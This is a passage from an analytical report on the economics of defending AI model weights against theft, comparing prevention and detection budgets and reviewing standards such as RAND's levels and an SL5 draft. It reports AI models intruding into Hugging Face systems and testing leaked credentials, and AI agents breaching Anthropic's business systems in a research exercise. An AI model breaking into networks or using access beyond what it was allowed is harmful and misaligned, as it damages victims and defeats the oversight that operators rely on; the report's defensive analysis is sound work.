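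The Anthropic incidents may be more informative about the victims. Researchers normally learn about an intrusion because the victim or an outsider noticed its effects. Here Anthropic had the attacker's records, which list intrusions whether or not anyone noticed them and so give the total needed to calculate a detection rate. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything. Two misses out of two are still compatible with a detection rate as high as 78%. These organisations also had weak passwords and other basic flaws that an AI developer should have fixed. If police seized a hacking group's servers, the list of victims on them could provide a much larger sample of the same kind.

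### Hugging Face and the July attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. The models moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend, and the company's detection software, which uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise, connected the signs of an attack. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it said it had found the intrusion earlier that week. It didn't yet know whose models were responsible.

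The intruder was inside for about two and a half days, according to a later technical account by Hugging Face. That is far shorter than the months in Mandiant's espionage cases, but a thief who needed 15 hours to copy a compressed model would still have had time to finish. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

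The attack was also unusually noisy. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, mostly from logs the intruder left on an outside computing service. An intruder working for a government might take a few dozen actions over several months and delete the logs. Hugging Face's success is good evidence that a well-equipped company can catch a fast, automated attack, but weak evidence that it could catch a slow one.

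Decoy credentials might have caught this intruder earlier. On 10 July, the day before the break-in, one of the models found and tested 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. If Hugging Face had planted fake credentials in similar places, the model might have tried one and set off an alarm.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents got in through third-party software, and Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that they reached sales, human resources and IT systems.

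Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had obtained some internal data, but said they hadn't reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting security flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

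Of the 2026 incidents, this one is closest to a staged intrusion against an AI developer, because outsiders attacked a live company network. If Anthropic's account is right, its detectors at least partly worked. But one success is compatible with a detection rate as low as 5%, and the attack was on business systems rather than the servers that hold weights. Anthropic presumably guards those servers better, but a state would presumably try harder than Cathedral to stay hidden.

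Anthropic could learn more by comparing its alerts with Cathedral's record of what the agents did. If the alerts covered only the agents' last few steps, a thief who stopped earlier would have gone unnoticed. The comparison would also show whether the alerts came before or after the agents obtained any data.

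## Dividing a budget between prevention and detection

A developer that has set its total security budget still has to divide it between preventing theft and detecting it. Published models give very different answers, from an even split to spending nothing on detection. They differ mostly because they make different assumptions about the recoverable share θ, the fraction of the loss that the developer can still avoid after an alarm.

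### A small model of the split

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. The developer spends *x* on prevention and *y* on detection, in millions of dollars, and its expected loss is

v₀ × e^(−ax) × [1 − θ(1 − e^(−by))] × L.

Here v₀ is the initial vulnerability and *L* is the loss, as in the Gordon-Loeb model. If *a* is 0.05, each $1 million spent on prevention removes about 5% of the remaining risk. The term 1 − e^(−by) is the detection rate. If *b* is 0.2, the first $1 million spent on detection catches about 18% of thefts, and each later million catches a smaller share.

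The first dollar of prevention reduces the expected loss at a rate of *a*. The first dollar of detection reduces it at a rate of θb, because noticing a theft saves only the share θ. Detection therefore deserves its first dollar only if

θb > a.

With these numbers, θ has to be above 25%. Even then, detection becomes less productive as it grows, while prevention keeps removing 5% of whatever risk is left. After *y* has gone into detection, the next dollar reduces the loss at a rate of θbe^(−by)/(1 − θ + θe^(−by)). Setting this equal to *a* gives the best amount of detection:

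y\* = (1/b) × ln[θ(b − a)/(a(1 − θ))].

Everything beyond that should go to prevention. The last column of the table shows the saving, in spending and expected losses combined, compared with the best budget that contains no detection. It assumes an initial expected loss of $400 million and a developer that also chooses its total budget well.

| Recoverable share θ | Best detection spending | Saving over prevention alone |
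|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | $0 |
| 30% | $1.3 million | $0.1 million |
| 50% | $5.5 million | $2.6 million |
| 80% | $12.4 million | $14 million |

Just above the threshold, buying detection makes little difference to the developer's expected loss. Buying it when θ is well below the threshold is expensive. If θ is 20% and the developer splits $60 million evenly between prevention and detection, its expected loss is $71 million, compared with $20 million if it spends everything on prevention.

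The best dollar amount to spend on detection doesn't depend on the size of the loss, or on the budget once the budget is large enough. At θ = 80%, detection should take about $12 million of either a $20 million or a $100 million budget. That is 62% of the smaller budget but only 12% of the larger one, so a fixed share, such as a third, can't be right for both.

Response speed can matter more than either kind of spending, because it changes θ. Suppose one alarm in five comes early enough to avert the whole loss, and the rest avert 4% of it, as in the earlier example of a completed theft. Then θ is about 23%, and detection should get none of the budget. If two alarms in five come in time, θ is about 42%, and detection should get $4 million.

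### When prevention runs into diminishing returns

The model favours prevention because it assumes that preventing theft never gets harder. In Gordon and Loeb's class I function, where the chance of a breach is v/(αz + 1), prevention gets harder as spending rises. With α = 0.05, the first $1 million removes about 5% of the risk, but after $5 million the rate has fallen to 4% of the remaining risk per $1 million. That equals θb when θ is 20%, so from then on detection should get part of the money.

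At θ = 4%, detection is worth buying only once the developer has spent $105 million on prevention. That is more than the recommended total of $69 million that the class I formula gives for a $1 billion loss and a 40% chance of a breach. For a $10 billion loss, the formula gives $263 million, so a developer facing that loss should buy some detection even though it saves only 4% of the loss from each theft it catches.

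A more capable attacker doesn't necessarily change which kind of spending comes first. If a state's skill makes prevention and detection each a tenth as productive, θ still has to be above 25%. The order changes only if the attacker is better at defeating one than the other, as with a group that breaks in by ordinary means but hides unusually well.

The small model also assumes a fixed number of attacks. Ebel and Mitra warn that spending too little to deter an attacker may lead the attacker to try harder. Several published models let the attacker respond to detection as well.

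### Detection as a deterrent

Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005), in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, study a firm that already has preventive controls and is considering a detector. They find that the detector can either benefit the firm, by deterring hackers, or harm it, depending on the detection and false-alarm rates the firm chooses when configuring it.

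A simplified game with invented numbers shows how both can happen. A hacker gains $1,000 from a break-in but pays a $4,000 penalty if caught, so a 25% chance of being caught removes the expected profit. The firm pays $100 to investigate a user and recovers $1,000 if it finds an intrusion, so it investigates only when an intrusion is at least 10% likely.

Without a detector, attacks settle at the rate where investigating is only just worthwhile, which is 10% of users.

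Now the firm buys a detector that catches 50% of intrusions and has a 5% false-alarm rate. If the firm investigates half of its alarms, a hacker has a 25% chance of being caught. Attacks settle at the level where an alarm is 10% likely to be real, which happens when only 1.1% of users are hackers.

If the detector catches only 20% of intrusions, hacking stays profitable even if the firm investigates every alarm. The firm also has to investigate some users who set off no alarm, so attacks settle at the level where a user who sets off no alarm is 10% likely to be an intruder. At that level, 11.7% of users are attackers, more than before the firm bought the detector.

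Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu point out in a study of firewalls and detectors that how a firm configures one security technology affects how it should configure the others. For example, a developer that restricts access to its weights gets fewer false alarms, so it can make its detector more sensitive.

Deterring a state is much harder than deterring the hackers in this game. Take the earlier example of a state that values the weights at $10 billion and pays $10 million per attempt, and suppose that getting caught costs it another $90 million. If the alarm comes after the copy is out, the state profits by $9.9 billion even if it is certain to be caught. If the alarm comes in time to stop the copying, the developer would have to stop 99% of attempts to make them unprofitable.

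A criminal gang might expect $20 million from selling the weights, spend $1 million on the attempt and stand to lose $30 million if caught. Stopping 38% of its attempts would be enough to deter it. Deterrence is therefore a good reason to spend on detection against criminals, but a weak one against a state that badly wants the model.

### Models in which the damage grows with time

Attackers can also spend money on hiding. In *Optimal Security Investments in a Prevention and Detection Game*, Barreto, Cárdenas and Bensoussan look for an equilibrium between a defender and an attacker who each repeatedly decide how to spend a budget. The defender pays for prevention and for detecting intruders and restoring the system. The attacker pays to find vulnerabilities and then for the infrastructure to exploit them and stay hidden.

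The attacker's spending on stealth would lower *b* in the small model, and the effect on the developer's budget depends on θ. At θ = 30%, a fall in *b* from 0.2 to 0.15 is enough to make detection not worth buying. At θ = 80%, a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the best detection budget from $12.4 million to $13.9 million, because thefts are still worth catching but catching them requires more spending.

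A simpler model appears in Yang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Security evaluation of cyber networks under advanced persistent threats*. For a machine that other machines can't infect, the long-run chance that an attacker controls it is

A/(A + PR),

where *A* is the strength of the attack, *P* of prevention and *R* of recovery. Both *P* and *R* are proportional to spending, and they multiply each other, so an even split of a fixed budget always gives the lowest chance. Spending everything on prevention would be the worst choice, since an intruder who got in once would stay forever. Recovery in this model doesn't depend on noticing anyone, so it resembles scheduled rebuilding more than detection.

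*Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) adds imperfect sensors. The defender first hardens its machines. If it spends *X* on one machine and the attacker puts in effort *Y*, the attacker takes over that machine with probability Y/(Y + X). Sensors then indicate which machines the attacker seems to control, and the defender spends the rest of its budget cleaning them up. Spending more on cleanup speeds recovery, and the loss is proportional to the recovery time.

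The main result is that a defender with better sensors should spend more on prevention and less on clean-up. Suppose a developer has $4 million to clean up two machines and, not knowing which one an intruder controls, would spend $2 million on each. If a sensor identifies the compromised machine, the developer can still spend $2 million cleaning it and move the other $2 million to prevention.

The proof is informal and looks only at what happens after an alarm, although better sensors also make silence more reassuring. Numerical solutions in the paper support the result. In a two-machine example with perfect sensors, the percentage saving is largest when the chance that the attacker controls a machine is about 10%. (The accompanying theorem puts the peak near zero instead, which doesn't match the calculated curves.)

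This model assumes sensors are free, so it covers how a developer should use the detectors it already has, not how many to buy. When the developer has to pay for detection, as in the small model, the best detection budget first rises and then falls as the technology improves. The table uses θ = 80% and *a* = 0.05.

| Productivity of detection (*b*) | Best detection spending |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | $0 |
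| 0.1 | $13.9 million |
| 0.2 | $12.4 million |
| 0.4 | $8.3 million |

The 2025 model also holds the attacker's effort fixed. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) lets it vary. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a plan and the other sees it before acting. Here the defender of an AI system pays for testing, which finds and fixes flaws before an attacker can use them, and for incident response, which ends a break-in sooner. Applied to weight theft, testing is prevention, while incident response covers both detecting an intruder and removing them.

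The attacker and the defender race to find a flaw. The defender finds and fixes it at rate *m*, and if the attacker wins, the defender repairs the damage at rate μ. The attacker earns *v* for each unit of time it stays in. It pays *c* for each unit of search effort, which finds flaws at rate *r*. The attacker gives up if

mμ ≥ vr/c.

The defender can reach this threshold through better testing, faster repair or a mixture, but it may not be worth the cost. In the paper's main example, both rates start at 1, the threshold is 4, and each unit of time under attack costs the defender 8. Raising either rate by one unit has a price:

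| Prices per unit | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Testing costs 1 or less, or repair costs 0.25 or less | Spend enough to deter the attacker |
| Testing costs 2 or more, and repair costs 6 or more | Buy nothing extra |
| Anything else | Buy some of one or both, and accept some attacks |

In another illustrative example, attacks are cheap (*c* = 0.25). A defender that can buy only testing raises *m* to 2.78, while one that can also buy faster repair does best with *m* at 1.21 and μ at 2.30. Attackers get in 58% of the time in both cases, but the option to buy faster repair cuts the expected time under attack from 0.58 units to 0.25.

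Cutting testing to pay for faster repair would be a clear improvement for a company whose losses build up by the hour. But a developer whose weights a thief can copy in an hour or two would be just as likely to lose them.

If the attacker instead wins a single prize worth *G* as soon as it gets in, repair has no effect on its profit, so only prevention can deter it. The condition for deterrence becomes *m* ≥ Gr/c.

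Repair matters again if the theft takes time. If copying takes *T* days, the thief has probability e^(−μT) of finishing before the defender responds, and the required *m* is multiplied by that probability. If noticing and removing an intruder takes 60 days on average, the developer needs 3% less prevention to deter a two-day theft and 88% less to deter a 125-day theft.

### The case for spending nothing on detection

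*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes the strongest case for prevention alone. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve, but the views are their own and the work is preliminary. They study AI agents in finance, such as systems that trade or make payments, and they chose their parameters to illustrate the mathematics rather than to match real data.

The argument starts by separating harm that a firm can undo from harm that it can't, such as a payment that has already settled. Detection reduces the reversible harm but can't touch the irreversible harm. Prevention reduces the irreversible harm twice over, because it removes opportunities and also makes attacking less rewarding. If *B* is the total budget and *y* is the part that goes to detection, the total risk is

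he^(−y) + λ(1 + δy)e^(−2(B − y)).

Here *h* is the reversible harm before any spending on detection, and λ is the attacker's capability. The term δ measures how far detection pushes attackers towards routes that detectors don't cover.

Moving the first small amount *ε* from prevention to detection saves *hε* of reversible harm and adds λ(2 + δ)e^(−2B)*ε* of irreversible harm. Detection should therefore get nothing once

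λ ≥ he^(2B)/(2 + δ).

If *B*, *h* and δ are all 1, the threshold is about 2.46. At a capability of 3.7, total risk is 1.50 if the whole budget goes to prevention and 2.65 if half goes to detection. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that defenders should cut detection sooner as attackers become more capable, although the usual instinct is to watch more closely.

However, the threshold rises steeply with the budget. Doubling the defender's budget to 2 raises the threshold to 18.2, and the best policy at a capability of 3.7 then gives 22% of the money to detection. The theorem therefore applies to a defender whose budget is small relative to the attacker's capability. That may well describe a company facing a state, but companies needn't cut detection whenever attackers improve, because they may also be able to raise more money.

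### Does detection push thieves towards hidden routes?

A separate theorem in the monograph supports the δ term. In that theorem, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between a route that detectors cover and one that they don't. In the numerical example, moving from no detection to heavy detection raises the share of effort on the uncovered route from 14% to 99.8%, and the harm done through that route from 0.15 to 0.40.

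For weight theft, this example supports spending on detection. In the monograph, the two routes cause different kinds of harm, and the hidden route's harm is worse. But stolen weights are the same whichever route the thief used, so the developer should add the harm from both routes. Undetected harm across both falls from 1.08 to 0.40. The attacker uses the hidden route more but gets much less overall because it has lost its better option.

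The increase in attacks on the hidden route also depends on the attacker having a fixed amount of effort to divide between the routes. An attacker that could buy unlimited effort at a constant price would spend whatever was profitable on each route separately, so detection would reduce attacks on the monitored route without adding any to the hidden one. A real intelligence agency is probably somewhere in between, because it has plenty of money but a limited number of skilled staff.

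### Detection as a running cost

According to the monograph's last chapter, defenders have to keep paying to update detectors as attackers improve, whereas removing a dangerous capability altogether costs money once and works against every future attacker.

In the example, the attacker's capability grows at a rate *g* a year and the defender discounts future costs at 10% a year, so the present value of the cost of keeping detection up to date is 0.5/(0.1 − *g*). This is 5 if the attacker doesn't improve, 10 at 5% growth and 50 at 9% growth, while removing the capability costs 2 in every case. Nagaraj and Lee caution that these costs aren't directly comparable, because the two kinds of spending protect against different harms.

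A developer can permanently remove some routes to its weights, for example by disconnecting a machine that stores backups from the network. It can't do this for the machines that serve customers, because they have to send data out. Most of its other defences need constant repair, since attackers keep finding new flaws in the software.

The monograph also covers this weaker kind of prevention, whose advantage over detection grows without limit only if a more capable attacker finds no new ways in. If the attacker keeps finding them, the cost of prevention also rises, and the ratio between the two costs levels off. AI systems that quickly find software vulnerabilities make the second case more likely for a developer.

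### Testing the premise on weight theft

The zero-detection theorem assumes that review can't intercept an irreversible act. The monograph justifies this by treating the act as instantaneous, so it is over by the time anyone notices. That is reasonable for an executed trade. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the assumption fails if the act takes time, and that detection can then prevent some of the harm.

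Copying a large file takes time, so one can extend the formula to allow for interruption. Suppose detection can avert a share θ of the irreversible harm, and let *b* be the rate at which the first spending on detection raises the detection rate. Moving the first small amount *ε* to detection now changes the irreversible harm by

λ(2 + δ − θb)e^(−2B)*ε*.

If θb is greater than 2 + δ, this is negative, and detection reduces both kinds of harm. Detection is then worth some spending however capable the attacker is, so the threshold disappears. The condition is the small model's rule with prevention's productivity *a* equal to 2, plus a penalty δ for pushing attackers elsewhere. If detection is four times as productive as prevention, as in the small model, and δ is 1, θ has to exceed 37.5% instead of 25%.

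Whether a developer meets that condition depends mainly on how long the copying takes. The table assumes that detection takes 60 days on average and that the developer takes one day to respond. Stopping the copying prevents the whole loss, and an alarm that comes too late to stop it prevents 4% of the loss.

| Time needed to copy the weights | Recoverable share θ | Best detection spending in the small model |
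|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 4% | $0 |
| 12.5 days | 21% | $0 |
| 125 days | 88% | $15 million |

The case for spending only on prevention holds up for the two faster thefts but fails for the slowest, even with the penalty for pushing attackers elsewhere.

The developer can partly choose which row it is in by capping outgoing data and checking its model's responses. Nagaraj and Lee reasonably count such deliberate delays as prevention, but the delay also makes detection worth buying. In the small model, detection saves about $21 million more than it costs when a theft takes 125 days instead of 12.5. A cap that costs less than that would pay for itself even if it never stopped a thief on its own. A developer with little money should therefore pay for the cap before adding more detectors.

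If the developer can't slow the copying, the case for detection rests on the other things it protects. At θ = 4%, detection would have to be more than 25 times as productive as prevention to justify spending the first dollar on it. Counting the next model lowers this threshold. In the earlier example, evicting an intruder averted $290 million of a total expected loss of $1.5 billion, so θ is about 19%. Detection would then need to be only about five times as productive as prevention, which is plausible for a developer that has already fixed its most obvious weaknesses but still has alerts that nobody reads.

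## Spending decisions when losses give no feedback

The best split between prevention and detection depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk, and few companies can calculate that. Many instead learn from experience, spending more after they suffer a breach or see another company suffer one.

Shaikh and Siponen (2023), in *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance*, studied 722 British firms and found that the more a breach cost, the more likely the firm was to raise its security spending. The effect was stronger when an outsider had discovered the breach. They also cite interviews suggesting that firms without incidents prefer to leave things as they are.

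Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, studied four companies that had major breaches and found that such companies immediately and substantially raise their security spending. After its 2013 breach, for example, the retailer Target said it would speed up a planned $100 million investment in chip cards. This response may be becoming less common. Leyden (2025) reports an IBM survey in which 49% of organisations planned to invest in security after a breach, down from 63% a year earlier.

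### The case for waiting

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn argued in 2003 that waiting for a breach can be rational. They used the idea of a real option, which is the right to make a business decision later instead of now.

In an example that Gordon and colleagues retell, a company can hire security consultants for the rest of the year for $1 million. The consultants would prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal chances. Hiring them now would save an average of $1.44 million over 12 months, or $440,000 after the fee. However, the company will learn the true figure after one month. If it waits, it can hire them only if the figure is $200,000, which would save $1.2 million after the fee over the remaining 11 months. The chance of this is 50%, so waiting is worth $600,000 on average, or $160,000 more than hiring them now.

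Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore's iterated weakest link model (2009) applies similar reasoning to choosing which threats to defend against. In each round, the defender decides which routes to guard, and the attacker uses the cheapest route left open. Only the attacker knows what each route costs. Since an attack reveals the cheapest open route, an uncertain defender may do better to leave some routes open and guard each one only after attackers use it.

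Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has ten routes it could guard, at $1 million a year each. Only three are worth attacking, but the company doesn't know which. Each year an attacker uses one of the three, if any is still unguarded, and causes a $15 million loss. Guarding all ten for ten years costs $100 million. A company that guards each route only after an attack loses $45 million in three attacks and spends $24 million on guarding, for a total of $69 million.

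British banks learned in roughly this way. After they introduced chip cards, criminals moved to online purchases and to foreign cash machines that didn't check the chip. The banks could see where the fraud had gone, which allowed many of them to respond by adding protection for online payments.

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved a more general result in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*. Their defender starts out knowing nothing about its own weaknesses and, after each attack, shifts some of its budget towards the steps the attacker used. Over many attacks, the attackers' average profit approaches what they would have made against the best fixed plan chosen with full knowledge of the system. If there are ten possible steps, and each dollar spent defending a step raises the attacker's cost by a dollar, the attackers' average extra profit over that benchmark is at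 most 14% of the defender's budget after 100 attacks, and about 1% after 10,000.

### When the expensive attacks are silent

All three arguments assume that the defender finds out about attacks. Barth and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and also assume that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can move its budget freely. Theft of model weights could easily violate the first two assumptions, since a developer may never notice it and a single theft could be catastrophic.

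In the consultants example, suppose that $160,000 of the $200,000 monthly loss would come from unnoticed thefts. After a month, the company sees losses of $40,000 whichever figure is true, so it decides not to hire the consultants and gives up an average gain of $440,000. A company that knew it would learn nothing by waiting would hire them at once. If the company has some chance of learning the true figure within the month, and that chance is the same for both figures, waiting pays only if the chance is above about 43%.

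The next table shows the total cost over ten years in the example with ten routes.

| Policy | Attacks are visible | Attacks are silent |
|---|---|---|
| Guard all ten routes | $100 million | $100 million |
| Guard each route after an attack | $69 million | $150 million |

If the company doesn't notice the attacks, waiting means it loses $15 million every year and never guards anything. If each attack costs $1 billion, waiting is a mistake even when the company notices the attacks, because it loses $3 billion before it guards the right routes.

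Under Barth and colleagues' method, a step that the defender has never seen an attacker use gets no money, so an undetected thief can keep using it for free. The method's guarantee is also useful only after many attacks, and a developer may face only a few serious attempts on its weights. After five attacks in the example above, the limit on the attackers' advantage is larger than the whole budget, so it guarantees nothing. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no next round in which to use what it learned.

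Computer scientists study learning from hidden losses under the name "partial monitoring". *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018), which completes a classification of these problems, measures a learner by its regret: its total loss minus the loss from the best single action in hindsight. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains the four classes in plain terms:

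- Trivial: there is nothing to learn.
- Easy: information is cheap. The learner needs four times as many rounds to halve its average regret.
- Hard: information is expensive. Halving the average regret takes eight times as many rounds.
- Hopeless: no information can show which action is best, so the average regret never shrinks towards zero.

A developer faces a hopeless problem if it gets no feedback on whether a state has stolen its weights, even if it has paid for stronger defences. The problem becomes hard instead of hopeless if the developer can pay for an investigation that would reliably reveal a theft.

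### What a quiet year says about prevention

A developer also can't easily learn from experience whether its prevention works. Suppose it thinks its defences are equally likely to be strong, stopping 90% of a state's theft attempts, or weak, stopping 10%. The state tries once a year, failed attempts leave no trace, and the developer notices 10% of successful thefts. The chance of a year in which it notices no theft is 99% with strong defences and 91% with weak ones. One such year raises the probability that the defences are strong from 50% to only 52%, and ten in a row raise it to 70%.

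If the developer noticed 90% of successful thefts, a single year with no detected theft would raise the probability to 83%. Good detection therefore helps a developer judge its spending on prevention, a benefit not included in the small model of the budget split.

Ordinary accounting makes the problem worse. Gordon and colleagues explain that companies can't observe the losses they prevented, so they have to estimate the benefit of security spending by subtracting their actual losses from the losses they would have expected without it. A theft that nobody notices counts as zero in this calculation. A developer that expected to lose $400 million and saw no theft would credit its security with saving $400 million, even if a state had copied the weights.

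### Budgets follow what people can see

Suppose a developer loses $20 million a year to criminals and notices all of these incidents. Suppose it also faces a 5% chance each year of a state theft that costs $1 billion, and would notice only one such theft in ten. State theft then accounts for $50 million of the $70 million average annual loss, or 71%. But in 99.5% of years the developer sees only the criminal incidents, so if it based its budget on last year's incidents, it would spend everything on stopping criminals.

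That could still be the right budget if no affordable defence would stop the state. But the developer would need other evidence, since its incident log would look the same either way.

Publicity also affects what companies spend on. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) found that after a data breach, companies hire more security staff, but also more lawyers and public relations staff. Media coverage and public interest shifted the hiring towards security, and a theft that stays secret attracts neither.

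A security team that can't show which thefts it prevented may instead report what it can count, such as alerts handled, flaws fixed or employees trained. It can often raise these numbers without making the model's weights any harder for a state to steal. Disconnecting a backup machine from the network might protect the weights more, but it would count as only one finished task.

Managers' own interests also affect spending. Gordon and colleagues found that major breaches often lead to changes among a company's senior executives. An executive who could lose their job if a theft were discovered has a reason not to look for one. The same fear can also increase spending. In the consultants example, the security chief would take the blame for a breach and so wants to hire them immediately.

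### Losses that fall on other people

Even a developer that could see every theft would spend too little if most of the harm fell on others. Gordon and colleagues extended the Gordon-Loeb model in 2015 to cover this. A company that counts only its own loss, *L*ₚ, spends what the original model recommends. The best spending *z* for society also takes in everyone else's loss, *L*ₑ, and minimises

S(z, v)(Lₚ + Lₑ) + z,

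where S(z, v) is the chance of a breach.

The executives they interviewed gave little or no thought to outside losses when they set security budgets.

The table applies this to the earlier class I example, with a vulnerability of 40% and a private loss of $1 billion. If the developer ignores outsiders, it always spends $69 million, which leaves an 8.9% chance of theft.

| Loss to outsiders | Best spending if everyone's losses count | Chance of theft at that spending |
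|---|---|---|
| $0 | $69 million | 8.9% |
| $1 billion | $106 million | 6.3% |
| $9 billion | $263 million | 2.8% |
| $99 billion | $874 million | 0.9% |

With a $9 billion loss to outsiders, the developer should spend about $190 million more than it would choose to. This would reduce outsiders' expected losses by $550 million, but the developer's own by only about $60 million, less than a third of the extra cost.

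Stolen weights could belong in the lower rows. If a state used a stolen model to attack hospitals or power companies, most of the victims would have no connection to the developer. The developer's own loss might be small, because a state that kept its copy private wouldn't take customers from it. If a secret theft would cost the developer $50 million or less, the same formula gives a spending level of zero.

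### Outside testing

Testing can replace some of the missing feedback. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model with a stage before any attack, in which the defender pays to reduce its uncertainty about its own flaws. Simulated intrusions by outsiders serve the same purpose.

In the example with ten routes, a test that found all three usable routes would let the company guard only those, for $30 million over ten years instead of the $100 million needed to guard all ten. If the testers find only two, a silent thief can use the third every year, and the company loses $150 million on top of the $20 million it spends on guarding. It would have done better to skip the test and guard every route. Testers who are less skilled than a state are likely to miss the routes that the state would use, and a developer that chooses its own testers can choose lenient ones.

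### Mandatory standards

A government can require protection that a company would never have bought based on its own experience. Gordon and colleagues show that the effect of such a requirement depends on whether the company was already spending its money well and whether it can increase its budget.

Suppose two kinds of preventive control are equally productive, and a company with $60 million spends $30 million on each. In a two-part version of the class I formula, with the same vulnerability and productivity as before, the chance of a breach is 6.4%. If a rule requires $50 million for the first kind and the budget is fixed, $10 million is left for the second, and the chance rises to 7.6%. If the company instead meets the rule by adding $20 million to its budget, it can still spend $30 million on the second kind, and the chance falls to 4.6%. A rule can also help on a fixed budget if the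 company was dividing its money badly.

Gordon and colleagues note that standards can take years to agree on, while threats change within days or months. Regulators also have trouble learning from experience, because if nobody notices thefts at the companies that follow a standard, regulators can't tell whether the standard works or misses the route thieves are using.

### Liability

If courts made a developer pay for all the harm that its stolen model caused, other people's losses would become the developer's own, and it would have a reason to spend the full amount. Gordon and colleagues point out that this works only if the losses can be traced to the company responsible. A victim of an AI-assisted attack may never learn which model the attacker used, let alone that it was stolen.

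If victims could trace the harm in one case out of ten, the developer would count only $900 million of the $9 billion loss to outsiders, and would spend $103 million instead of the $263 million that society needs. To make up for the other nine cases, courts would have to award ten times the actual harm, or $90 billion, which could bankrupt the developer before the victims were paid. Liability also gives the developer a reason to keep fewer access logs, since victims' lawyers could use them to prove the theft.

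## What security standards and AI developers choose

A security standard can commit a developer to protections that the incidents it has recorded would never have justified. Standards for model weights combine prevention and detection against criminals and ordinary state operations, but emphasize prevention against the most capable states. Developers' own commitments mostly don't extend to defending against those states.

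### Prevention and detection in RAND's levels

RAND sets benchmark measures for its security levels, and each level builds on the one below. The table sorts RAND's main recommendations by what they do.

| Measure | Level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Let fewer people access the weights | SL3 and SL4 | Prevents |
| Harden the software through which people use the model | SL3 and SL4 | Prevents |
| Confidential computing: decrypt the weights only inside protected hardware | SL3 and SL4 | Prevents |
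| Keep all copies on a few access-controlled, monitored systems | SL3 and SL4 | Both |
| Run a programme against insider threats | SL3 and SL4 | Both |
| Hire skilled outsiders to stage attacks | SL3 and SL4 | Both |
| Isolate the network that holds the weights | SL5 | Prevents |
| Build hardware that holds the weights and releases only answers | SL5 | Prevents |
| Cap outgoing data physically | SL5 | Prevents, and gives detectors more time |

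The full benchmarks are much longer, but none of these headline measures is solely for detection, and what RAND adds at SL5 is almost all prevention. That fits the small model of the budget split if leading states are even better at hiding than at breaking in. Suppose prevention is half as productive against such a state, and detection a tenth as productive. With the earlier figures, *a* falls to 0.025 and *b* to 0.02, so detection should get no money even if every alarm would save the whole loss.

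### The SL5 Standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, turns RAND's top security level into requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with security staff from several AI developers. The draft adapts 43 controls in ten families from a US government catalogue.

| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | Cap the data leaving the areas that hold weights |
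| Supply chain | 9 | Inspect hardware for tampering |
| Acquisition | 5 | Write security features into chip contracts |
| System integrity | 5 | Run only signed code on AI chips |
| Access control | 4 | Require two people to approve operations on weights |
| Physical protection | 3 | Put interlocking doors at every entrance |
| Personnel | 3 | Screen staff again every 13 to 18 months |
| Configuration | 1 | Block all software except an approved list |
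| Device identification | 1 | Make chips prove their identity before exchanging data |
| Programme management | 1 | Run an insider threat programme |

The whole SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. Each enclave is in a single building, and nobody may write and run code interactively there. Researchers must test and sign a program before it can access the weights.

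The draft includes a physical cap on what can leave an enclave because the cap should stop a theft "even if attempts go undetected". It treats monitoring and incident response as additions to the cap.

The draft leaves the size of the cap open. Suppose a thief compresses a 1 TB model 16-fold and the developer wants the theft to take at least five years. The cap would then be about 34 MB a day, or roughly 8 million tokens of text. Thousands of AI agents doing research could easily produce more than that. The draft therefore suggests removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only high-level plans for experiments, for less capable models outside to carry out.

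Of the 43 controls, only the insider threat programme is mainly meant to detect someone who might take the weights. Several others detect poisoned incoming data, or tampered and counterfeit hardware. The separate rules for buildings require intrusion alarms and a response within five minutes where protected material is in the open, or within 15 minutes where it is locked away. These rules follow the same logic as Schwartau's formula.

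The draft covers only measures that take years to put in place and leaves most of the rest to existing government baselines. It largely omits ordinary monitoring because a developer can buy it later, so its 43 controls are not a recommended budget split.

The design also doesn't suit models that serve the public, because its network has no outside connections. The draft is therefore written for a developer that uses its best models mainly for its own research.

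### The argument from lead time

A developer can install monitoring software in weeks, but it can't add shielding to a finished building or a security feature to a finished chip. The draft notes that chip makers have to include such features before they finalise a design. The security features of some current chips are still inadequate. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection of memory depends on the computer's main processor, which an intruder may control.

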